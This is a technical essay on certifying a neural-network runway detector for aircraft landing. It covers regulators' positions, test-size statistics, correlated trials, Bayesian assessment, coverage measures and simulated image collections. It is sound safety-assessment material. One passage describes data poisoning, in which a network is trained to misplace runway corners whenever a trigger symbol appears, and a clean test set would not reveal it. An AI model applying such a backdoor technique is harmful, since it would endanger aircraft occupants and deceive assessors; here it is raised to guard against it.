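The 2025 draft still limits the first issue to Level C and below, and to networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. EASA will not initially accept learned components at Level A or B either. A component does not get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. A runway detector whose errors could cause a crash therefore has no agreed route to approval, unless the rest of the system makes those errors less serious.

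### The FAA's objection

The FAA doubts that the draft standard requires the right evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours using existing aviation rules where they work and introducing AI gradually, starting with less critical functions and lower-risk aircraft such as drones. It also holds designers, not the AI, responsible for what a system does. EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to settle new questions one project at a time. An early case was a Level D system that recommends a cruising altitude.

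The roadmap also favours standards that industry agrees on, but the FAA objects that this standard focuses more on the development process than on evaluating the network that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects developers to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the runway detector |
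|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | Distance in pixels between reported and labelled corners |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it reports for a clear runway, and for a motorway in fog |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | Typical corner error on new approaches |
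| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | How certain it is that a corner is within two pixels |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | How far the corners move if the image gets slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | Images at every permitted distance and angle |

An assessor can judge the last of these only from the developer's data, because it isn't a property of the deployed network. The FAA's list therefore already calls for some evidence about the development process. The definition of unintended behaviour is also narrow. If the detector reports a dangerously wrong position on a clear day, within its domain, that counts as an error, not as unintended behaviour.

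One argument for process evidence is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", as EASA (2026) argues in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The committee behind the standard adds that a controlled process limits errors and unintended behaviour, and that the standard's ceiling at Level C guards against what nobody yet understands about the technology. The committee also describes its approach as performance-based, so the two sides differ less than the objection suggests. On one slide, it treats a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, which makes sense only relative to a permitted error rate, since no detector is right every time.

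Product tests also depend on process evidence. An assessor who receives only the finished detector can measure its accuracy on a set of images but can't tell whether the developer trained it on those images, or how many networks the developer tried before reporting the best score.

Still, the FAA seems right that measurements of the deployed network should come first. Rushby's preferred justification for process evidence about ordinary code is that a careful process makes faultless software more likely, but this can't justify such evidence for a network that is known to make errors. Two teams can follow the same steps and produce detectors of very different quality, and only tests of the detectors will show which is better. The assessor needs records of the process mainly to be able to trust those tests.

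### Starting from a pretrained network

This disagreement has practical consequences when a developer builds on a network that someone else trained. The Stanford runway detector began with DINOv2-S, a network from the technology company Meta. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta assembled 142 million images, trained a large network on them without labels, and then trained smaller networks, including DINOv2-S, to imitate it. Meta released the parameters but not the collection of images, so a runway developer can't inspect the training data.

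The developer can record the exact file of pretrained parameters, its supplier, its hash and the published account of its training, and then keep full records of the runway images, the further training and the tests. EASA's guidance similarly lets a developer who uses data from outside sources treat a later stage as the data's origin and explain how the source managed the data up to then. But this provision concerns data, and it is unclear whether an assessor would accept a file of parameters on the same terms.

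The first issue of the draft standard covers only supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. Read literally, that could exclude the Stanford detector because it uses DINOv2, which learned without labels, even though the detector's later training used labelled runways. EASA's proposal also covers unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

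Without the missing records, the developer can still measure the finished detector's errors and check that conversion did not make them worse. Showing that the test images are new to the network is harder, because the 142 million pretraining images may include pictures of the test airports. Pretraining used no labelled corners, so the network can't have memorised the answers, but familiarity with an airport could still make the test easier than an approach to a runway the network has never seen. To reduce this doubt, the developer can collect test images after the pretrained network is released, preferably at runways that are new or have new markings.

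Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. EASA warns of data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data without authorisation. An attacker could train a network to misplace the corners whenever a particular symbol appears in the image, and a test set without that symbol would not reveal it. Further training on clean images might weaken this response without removing it. A developer who must rule this out could train a network from scratch on images of known origin, but it would probably be less accurate. The public collection by Bougacha and colleagues has about 110,000 approach images, less than a thousandth of the number used to train DINOv2.

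## What a test result proves about the failure rate

Suppose the developer's records are in order and the runway detector has completed 2,995 test approaches without reporting a dangerously wrong position as valid. If the tests meet several conditions, this result is just enough to support a limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000 approaches with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion approaches without a dangerous error.

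### From clean approaches to a failure rate

If a detector fails dangerously in a share p of approaches, it gets through one approach safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent approaches with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that fails in 1 approach in 1,000 would get through 100 approaches about 90% of the time, so passing a test of that length means little. The developer needs enough approaches that the test would probably expose a detector this bad. If α is the largest acceptable chance that such a detector passes, then

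(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and the answer is close to 3 divided by p. The last column of the table is based on one aircraft flying 20 test approaches a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches needed with no failure | Approaches needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free test |
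|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 474,000 | 41 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | About 410,000 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a detector that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to meet the limit before anyone tested it.

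A detector that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One that fails in 1 approach in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 approaches. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a detector with a failure rate well below the limit.

A single failure doesn't make approval impossible, but it lengthens the test. The developer must now show that a detector at the limit would rarely fail as few as one time:

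(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a test that allows one failure needs 4,742 approaches, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300. The developer has to choose the length in advance. If the team plans 2,995 approaches, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, a detector that fails in 1 approach in 1,000 can pass either with no failures in the first 2,995 approaches or with one failure in all 4,742. Its chance of passing is then about 7.6% instead of 5%. If the team retrains the network to fix the failure, the count starts again from zero because the network is different.

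The limit of 1 in 1,000 came from assuming that an independent check catches 99% of the network's dangerous errors. By the same formula, the developer would need to observe 299 such errors, all caught, to show that the check misses no more than 1 in 100. If the network errs once in 1,000 approaches, collecting 299 errors takes about 299,000 approaches, almost exactly as many as testing the whole system against a limit of 1 in 100,000. Splitting the target therefore reduces test flying only if the developer can produce errors artificially, for instance by feeding false positions to the check. Artificial errors may be easier to catch than the network's own.

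### Video frames are not independent trials

The formula applies only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a framework for certifying Xwing's vision-based landing system, with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches. The test set had 3,488 real images. If these were independent trials without a failure, they would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,160 per image. But the images came from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one trial, nine flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 28%.

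The truth is somewhere between these figures, and a standard formula from survey statistics estimates where:

effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same flight. With about 388 images per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,488 images provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Durand and colleagues put all images of a landing in either the training data or the test data, but this doesn't make the test images independent of each other.

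Counting approaches instead of images removes much of the dependence, but not all of it, because approaches to the same runway share its markings and surroundings. A detector that misreads one runway will probably misread it every time, so 2,995 approaches to ten runways provide less evidence than 2,995 independent trials.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) review why software failures cluster. One reason is that a system's inputs change gradually, so once they drift into a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while. Salako and Zhao also found that in some scenarios a system with no failures in testing deserves less confidence than one with a few. A likely reason is that a system whose failures come in rare, long clusters is also likely to produce a long run of tests without a failure, whereas a few isolated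 failures are evidence against clustering.

The definition of a trial matters for other systems too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that allows or overrides each movement a self-driving car plans. They count each decision, rather than each camera sample, as a trial, and describe these trials as only approximately independent. They also show that logs that record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The runway detector's log must at least distinguish missed runways from wrong positions reported as valid.

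### Sampling, labels and reused tests

The formula gives a failure rate for whatever mixture of approaches the developer tested, so the mixture has to match real use. Even a random sample gives little evidence about uncommon conditions. If 5% of real approaches are in low sun, a sample of 2,995 contains about 150 of them. If none of the 150 produces a failure, that result rules out only failure rates above 2% in low sun. The detector can meet its overall limit while an airline that flies mostly early and late in the day faces a much higher risk.

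Wrong labels can hide real failures as well as create false ones. A label hides a failure when it contains the same mistake as the network's output, for instance when the labellers and the network both place a corner at the edge of the asphalt instead of the edge of the paint. If labels hide one dangerous error in five, the developer must show that the measured rate is below 1 in 1,250 to support a true rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,744 clean approaches. Salako and Muhammad leave label uncertainty out of their calculations and call it a challenge.

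Correcting labels can introduce bias. Someone usually checks the label, and sometimes changes it, when the network disagrees with it, but nobody checks the cases where they agree. Every correction therefore improves the score. A fairer review would also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree.

A developer who uses the test set to choose among networks can correct for the resulting bias by dividing α by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, α falls to 0.0025 and the required number of clean approaches only about doubles, from 2,995 to 5,989. The correction is valid however the candidates' errors are related.

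The same correction covers a team that submits up to 20 networks one after another, provided that the team learns only whether each one passed and stops at the first pass. Each new network then depends only on the fact that the earlier ones failed. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team keep the test images, run each network on them and return the results. They would also let that team describe failures to the developers in general terms, without showing them the failed examples. These descriptions help the developers improve the detector, but they also reveal information about the test, so the simple correction no longer applies. The safest remedy is to use new images for the final test.

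### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One unit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

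Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

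Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor should expect from software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the assessor knows nothing else about it, they calculate

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a detector that has completed 2,995 clean approaches has about an even chance of completing the next 2,995 without failure. To give a system even odds of surviving a billion hours, the assessor would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider a target of one failure per billion hours absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

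*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) does a similar calculation for self-driving cars, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test a car against the injury rate.

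According to these results, testing can still check whether the runway detector meets the 1 in 1,000 figure, but test flights alone cannot show that a network of any design meets the one-in-a-billion figure.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually have evidence from before testing, such as design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but the assessor must first express it as a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. For very reliable systems, which show few or no failures in testing, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

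*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

For the runway detector, suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable distribution puts all of that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After n clean approaches, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

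θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the earlier confidence, ε is the goal and p is the limit. Reaching 95% takes 755 clean approaches instead of 2,995. With an earlier confidence of only 10%, it takes about 5,200.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's example, with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Starting with 90% confidence that the vehicles met this goal reduced the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million, while starting with 10% confidence raised it to 476 million. Without further evidence, the method cannot support a failure rate lower than the goal, however many miles the vehicles drive without a failure.

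So the reply works, but it depends heavily on justifying the 90%. In a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues would base that figure partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is harder to see what would justify it for a network considered by itself. A good development process might, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record of success proves little. If a method has produced an adequate system n times out of n, and the assessor has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a chance of failure of more than 8%, and learning assurance is too new to have even ten successes.

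### Testing rare conditions more often

Developers can also test the most dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose steep approaches make up 1% of real approaches, and the developer simulates 500 of them and sees five failures. The failure rate on steep approaches is about 1%, so they contribute about 1% of 1%, or 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, to the overall rate. A random sample would need about 50,000 approaches to include as many steep ones. This shortcut works only if the developer knows how common steep approaches are and knows that the detector fails in simulation where it would fail in reality.

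Durand and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind, Bayesian safety validation. It fits a statistical map of where the detector fails, uses the map to choose further simulated tests, and weights the results by how often each condition should occur. In their example, the map had only two dimensions, distance and vertical approach angle. After 33 iterations, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, which is 58 times their target. They deliberately stopped early to show what a developer might do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it did better.

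This needs far fewer tests than random testing, and in 2023 Xwing was using the work to support its case to the FAA for an autonomous cargo aircraft. But a map of distance and angle can't reveal failures with other causes, such as one runway's unusual markings. Each simulated test also appears to use a single view, so the estimate is closer to a failure rate per image than to the failure rate per approach that the requirement specifies.

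Simulation can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that this could make ultra-high reliability testable for a system that receives one input a month, but not for a flight-control system that receives ten a second. Cheap computing has since eased that limit for some systems. If a computer could render and process 1,000 images a second, 1,000 such computers would get through 3 billion approaches of 800 images each in about a month. The main obstacle is now the simulator. If one real approach in a million contains something that misleads the detector and that the simulator never renders, the simulated tests will miss a failure rate at least a thousand times the target.

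### Generalisation bounds

The generalisation bounds that EASA wants can start from a network's error rate on its training images. One of the simplest applies when training could have produced any of N different networks:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training images, N is the number of networks the training could have chosen from, and the bound holds with confidence 1 − α. A larger N gives a looser bound because it makes it more likely that one of the networks fits the training images by luck.

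The result is useless for large networks. If each of the 21 million parameters in the Stanford detector's DINOv2-S network is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 672 million possible networks, and ln N is about 466 million. With 110,000 training images, as in Bougacha and colleagues' collection, the square root is about 46. The bound is therefore the training error plus 4,600 percentage points, which rules out no error rate, since none can exceed 100%. Reducing that margin to ten percentage points would take about 23 billion independent images.

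The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible network, including those that have memorised the training images. PAC-Bayes bounds are more refined and depend on how far training moved the parameters from a starting distribution chosen in advance. A pretrained network could help, since further training may change its parameters only slightly. But the pretrained parameters must not depend on the runway images used to calculate the bound, and a developer can't confirm this without Meta's training images. Researchers have obtained meaningful PAC-Bayes bounds for some large networks, but these are usually several per cent or more, far above 1 in 1,000.

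Testing on held-out images avoids most of this problem. The developer has fixed the network before the test, so N is 1 and the number of parameters no longer matters. With 10,000 independent test images and 95% confidence, the same formula adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate. But it requires far more images than necessary when failures are rare, because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every error rate, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million test images without an error under this formula, compared with 2,995 under the formula for failure-free trials.

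EASA left practical methods for obtaining these bounds to further research. The project behind EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* was set up to recommend methods and tools for meeting the agency's requirements. EASA's slides on the project list "quantifiable guarantees" among its aims, along with accounting for the quality and volume of the data. For a network of this size, a well-designed held-out test is the more promising source of such a guarantee. It needs no theory of how the network learned, but the test images must be independent and representative.

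### A failure probability fixed by the authority

In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that AI regulation requires risk to be acceptable without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. They propose that an authority first set a tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then use a statistical tool called RoMA to check whether the system meets the limit. RoMA needs the network's confidence scores but not its parameters or design, so an outside assessor could repeat the test.

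RoMA works on one image at a time:

1. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the image, none of them changed by more than a set amount.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them mathematically and tests again.
4. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, it calculates the chance that a random disturbance pushes the score past a failure threshold t.

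The last step uses the formula

P(failure) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An extension called gRoMA repeats the process on randomly chosen images from one category, such as pedestrians. It averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

RoMA uses the normal distribution to estimate probabilities far smaller than it could observe. Suppose the scores for one image average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a score above 0.5 means failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution puts the chance of exceeding it at about one in a billion. RoMA could reach this figure from 1,000 disturbed copies of the image even if none of them caused a failure. But if one disturbance in a million puts a streak of glare exactly where it fools the network, the true failure rate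 is a thousand times higher. The 1,000 copies would almost certainly not include that disturbance, and a test for normality can't detect what isn't in the sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and falsely certify an unsafe system.

The evidence that RoMA is accurate comes from much easier cases. An earlier study compared it with exact calculation on networks of 300 neurons from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones, and it took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. This result doesn't support Levy and Perl's claim that RoMA is accurate enough for mission-critical use. By 1% they seem to mean one percentage point, since in a separate test on text they give the difference between 94.44% and 94.61% as 0.17%. An error of one percentage point is ten times the runway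 detector's limit of 1 in 1,000.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a case study of an automatic braking system that is allowed one failure per billion operating hours. They divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They report no measured failure rate, so the case study doesn't show that any braking system would pass.

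It also doesn't reconcile the limit, which is per hour, with RoMA's result, which is a probability per disturbed image. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any one bad image could cause a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.3 billion billion images at one in a billion and 99% confidence.

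Another limitation is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. It estimates how often a disturbance makes those answers wrong, so a network that misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could still get an excellent score. The developer therefore needs an ordinary held-out test as well. The runway detector would also need a modified method, because it reports positions rather than choosing among categories.

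Still, separating the two decisions is a good idea. A public authority should decide how many failures to tolerate, and the developer shouldn't settle that quietly by choosing a convenient test. But Levy and Perl weaken this separation. When scores don't follow a bell curve, one of their remedies is to redefine the disturbances until the scores do. The choice of which disturbances the certificate covers would then depend partly on the statistics, when it should depend on what the camera will meet in use. Even without that remedy, the certificate would cover only the disturbances on the authority's list. If the list for the runway detector contained glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, a detector could pass on all three and still fail when snow covers the threshold stripes.

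## Whether the test images cover the conditions of use

Suppose that all 2,995 of the runway detector's clean test approaches took place around midday. Another 10,000 midday approaches would make the estimate of midday performance more precise, but the developer still wouldn't know how the detector performs in low sun. Running more tests of the same kind can fix a sample that is too small, but if the sample covers the wrong conditions, it only makes the developer more confident in an estimate for those conditions.

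*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each check it on 1,000 pictures. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the network would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers had enough pictures, and either could have reached this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs to match that ratio. A tester who photographed only cats could not, because they would have no result for dogs to weight.

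A data set is complete if it contains every relevant condition, and representative if those conditions occur in the same proportions as in use. If a complete set is unrepresentative, weighting the images can correct this as long as there are enough images of each condition. An incomplete set can only be corrected by adding images of the missing conditions.

### A grid of conditions for the runway detector

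A developer can check completeness by dividing the operational design domain into a grid. For example, three distances (far, middle or near), three sun positions (behind the aircraft, to the side or ahead), two runway surfaces (dry or wet) and two levels of visibility (clear, or hazy but still above the 8-kilometre minimum) make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Testing every combination on each of the roughly 980 runways in LARD 2.0, the image collection by Bougacha and colleagues, would take 35,280 tests. Adding six more conditions with three values each would raise the number to about 26 million.

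Some combinations cannot occur. If the grid included time of day, an aircraft flying west in the early morning would never have the sun ahead. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example that also starts with 36 combinations and has rules that exclude two of them. An assessor should read such rules closely, because a developer can easily rule out a combination as impossible when it is only unusual.

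Pairwise coverage reduces the number much further. It requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one test, and nine tests are enough for the runway grid:

| Test | Distance | Sun | Surface | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far | Behind | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | Far | Side | Wet | Clear |
| 3 | Far | Ahead | Dry | Hazy |
| 4 | Middle | Behind | Wet | Hazy |
| 5 | Middle | Side | Dry | Clear |
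| 6 | Middle | Ahead | Dry | Clear |
| 7 | Near | Behind | Dry | Clear |
| 8 | Near | Side | Dry | Hazy |
| 9 | Near | Ahead | Wet | Clear |

The table includes a wet runway with the sun ahead, haze with the sun ahead, and a wet runway in haze. No test combines all three, although sunlight reflecting off a wet runway through haze could plausibly hide the painted stripes. The nine tests cover 34 of the 60 possible combinations of three values.

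Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where one or two conditions are often enough to trigger a fault. It may work less well for vision models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer written questions about pictures. They damaged each picture in 20 ways, altered the wording or spelling of each question in 20 ways, and tried all 400 combinations. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so the average failure rate would have hidden the problem.

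Testing a pairwise selection of 25 combinations found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest disturbances first found 65% to 68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Even after a question had passed all 25 combinations of maximum strength, it had an 11% to 14% chance of failing under a milder one. These percentages do not carry over to a runway detector, which does not take questions as input, but they suggest that a developer should keep the failures of earlier candidate networks to guide what to test next. They also suggest that a developer should not assume that a network that passes in the worst permitted weather will pass in all milder conditions.

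Filling every cell of the grid also doesn't measure how often the detector fails. One clean approach in each of the 36 cells is weak evidence about any of them, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately in every cell would take about 108,000 clean approaches. Wiesbrock goes further and calls the results of combinatorial testing invalid without statistical information about where the system will be used. That is right for an accuracy figure but too harsh on the method, which can still find real failures in rare conditions without that information. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage this way in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, to select handwritten digits that put a network under stress.

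Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the grid. The developer states how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Random sampling from these probabilities then gives a representative test set. For the runway detector, the developer's figures could come from airport weather records and flight schedules. The assessor would have to check these figures as carefully as the images.

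### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

Structural coverage can reveal a missing test in conventional software, but for a network it shows little more than that the program ran. Every image passes through the same calculations, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks tested.

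*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and each produces a number in response to an image. The measure is

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image / all neurons

With a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the networks for everyday photographs. Unlike code coverage, the new measure could therefore still rise. *DeepXplore* also used it in a search for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors.

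A short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), argued that such searches probably find faults because they look for faults, and that high coverage has little to do with it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the link directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using standard methods that alter images slightly to fool a network, with an added term that pushed the images to activate more neurons. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

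These errors came from deliberate attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether neuron coverage would help find natural failures, such as those in low sun. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and say they do not claim that the measure is useless. But anyone using it as certification evidence has to show that it works. Another weakness is that its value depends on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from the same paper, coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

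Later measures avoid the threshold but have other problems. Neural Coverage, published in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when a tester adds images. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the first two images. The measure's designers ignore images that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

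*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and still lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Structural coverage measures may help developers generate unusual images, but an assessor has little reason to accept a coverage percentage as evidence that the test set is adequate.

### What EASA's MLEAP project found

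If the network's internals cannot show whether the tests are adequate, the evidence has to come from the data. EASA's two-year MLEAP project, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, examined how to check the data. Its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), draws on over 80 references and identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative.

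The team tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks that included finding damage in photographs of aircraft. No method could isolate even a subset of the factors. The report calls the information from these methods "fuzzy" and says experts must interpret it, partly because most of the tools were designed for other purposes. The methods gave no helpful results on speech recordings. The team still considered the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods, but found none that a developer could use alone.

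In MLEAP's tests, generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which fits the useless bound calculated earlier for the Stanford detector.

The report recommends using the operational design domain to decide which images to collect, and the trained model's errors to find where the collection is weak. The test set needs a safeguard, because if the developer also adds or removes test images in response to those errors, the test is no longer independent of the model.

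Given these findings, an assessor of the runway detector should distrust any single score for completeness. It would be more useful to have a table showing how many independent approaches fall in each cell of the grid, and a list of conditions that nobody recorded. For the earlier LARD images, that list would include weather and lighting.

### Simulated and satellite images in LARD 2.0

Real approaches are expensive to fly, so developers generate most of their images. LARD 2.0 uses five sources. Bing Maps and ArcGIS supply satellite pictures laid over terrain, Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings, and X-Plane and Flight Simulator render the whole scene. Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. They generated 30 views of each runway from each source, and about 110,000 images remained after quality control.

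The collection has two features that an assessor would want. It uses half of its airports for training and the other half for testing, so the test contains no runway that the network was trained on. Every source also renders the same list of aircraft positions, so a developer can compare sources without changing the geometry.

The collection deliberately covers some conditions better than others. The generator draws positions uniformly within each distance band, so an aircraft 2.9° off the centreline is as likely as one 0.1° off, whereas real pilots stay close to the centreline. Uniform sampling makes the coverage of positions more complete but less representative of real approaches. The collection also assumes optimal weather, so it has no images of haze or wet runways. Quality control removed images with badly degraded or missing markings. Most of these were presumably faults in the imagery,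 but real runways can also have worn paint.

The labels depend on an automatic step. Each source places the same runway in a slightly different position, sometimes several metres apart, so the team trained a second network to find the corners in pictures taken from directly above, then calculated separate coordinates for each source. This makes labelling fast, but if the second network misplaces the corners on runways with a certain style of marking, the same mistake will appear in both the training and test labels, and the test will not reveal it.

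The benchmark covers only the first stage of a landing system, which draws a box around each runway. A detector trained on runways inside the domain scored 0.97 out of 1 for average precision when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The score fell to 0.81 when the required overlap was three quarters. Under the looser standard, a box of the right size would count as correct even if it were displaced by a third of its width, which is about 15 metres for a runway 45 metres wide. The 0.97 therefore shows that the detector finds runways, but it is little evidence of whether a later stage could locate the corners to within two pixels.

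To measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of image, Bougacha and colleagues trained 11 more detectors. Five were trained on one image source each, five on four of the five sources, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five performed best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest, apparently because it had adapted to that simulator's textures. Bing Maps and ArcGIS images look much alike, and a detector trained on either source did reasonably well on the other. Leaving out one source reduced performance much less than training on only one.

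The benchmark contains no images from real flights, although the first version of LARD included some landing footage. A real camera would therefore be a sixth source, absent from all 11 training sets. The detectors trained on all but one of the five sources give the nearest available estimate of how well a network would perform on images from a real camera. That estimate is probably optimistic, because none of the five sources includes the effects of a dirty lens or a vibrating mount, and three of them are based on satellite imagery.

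### Before simulated tests count as evidence for real flights

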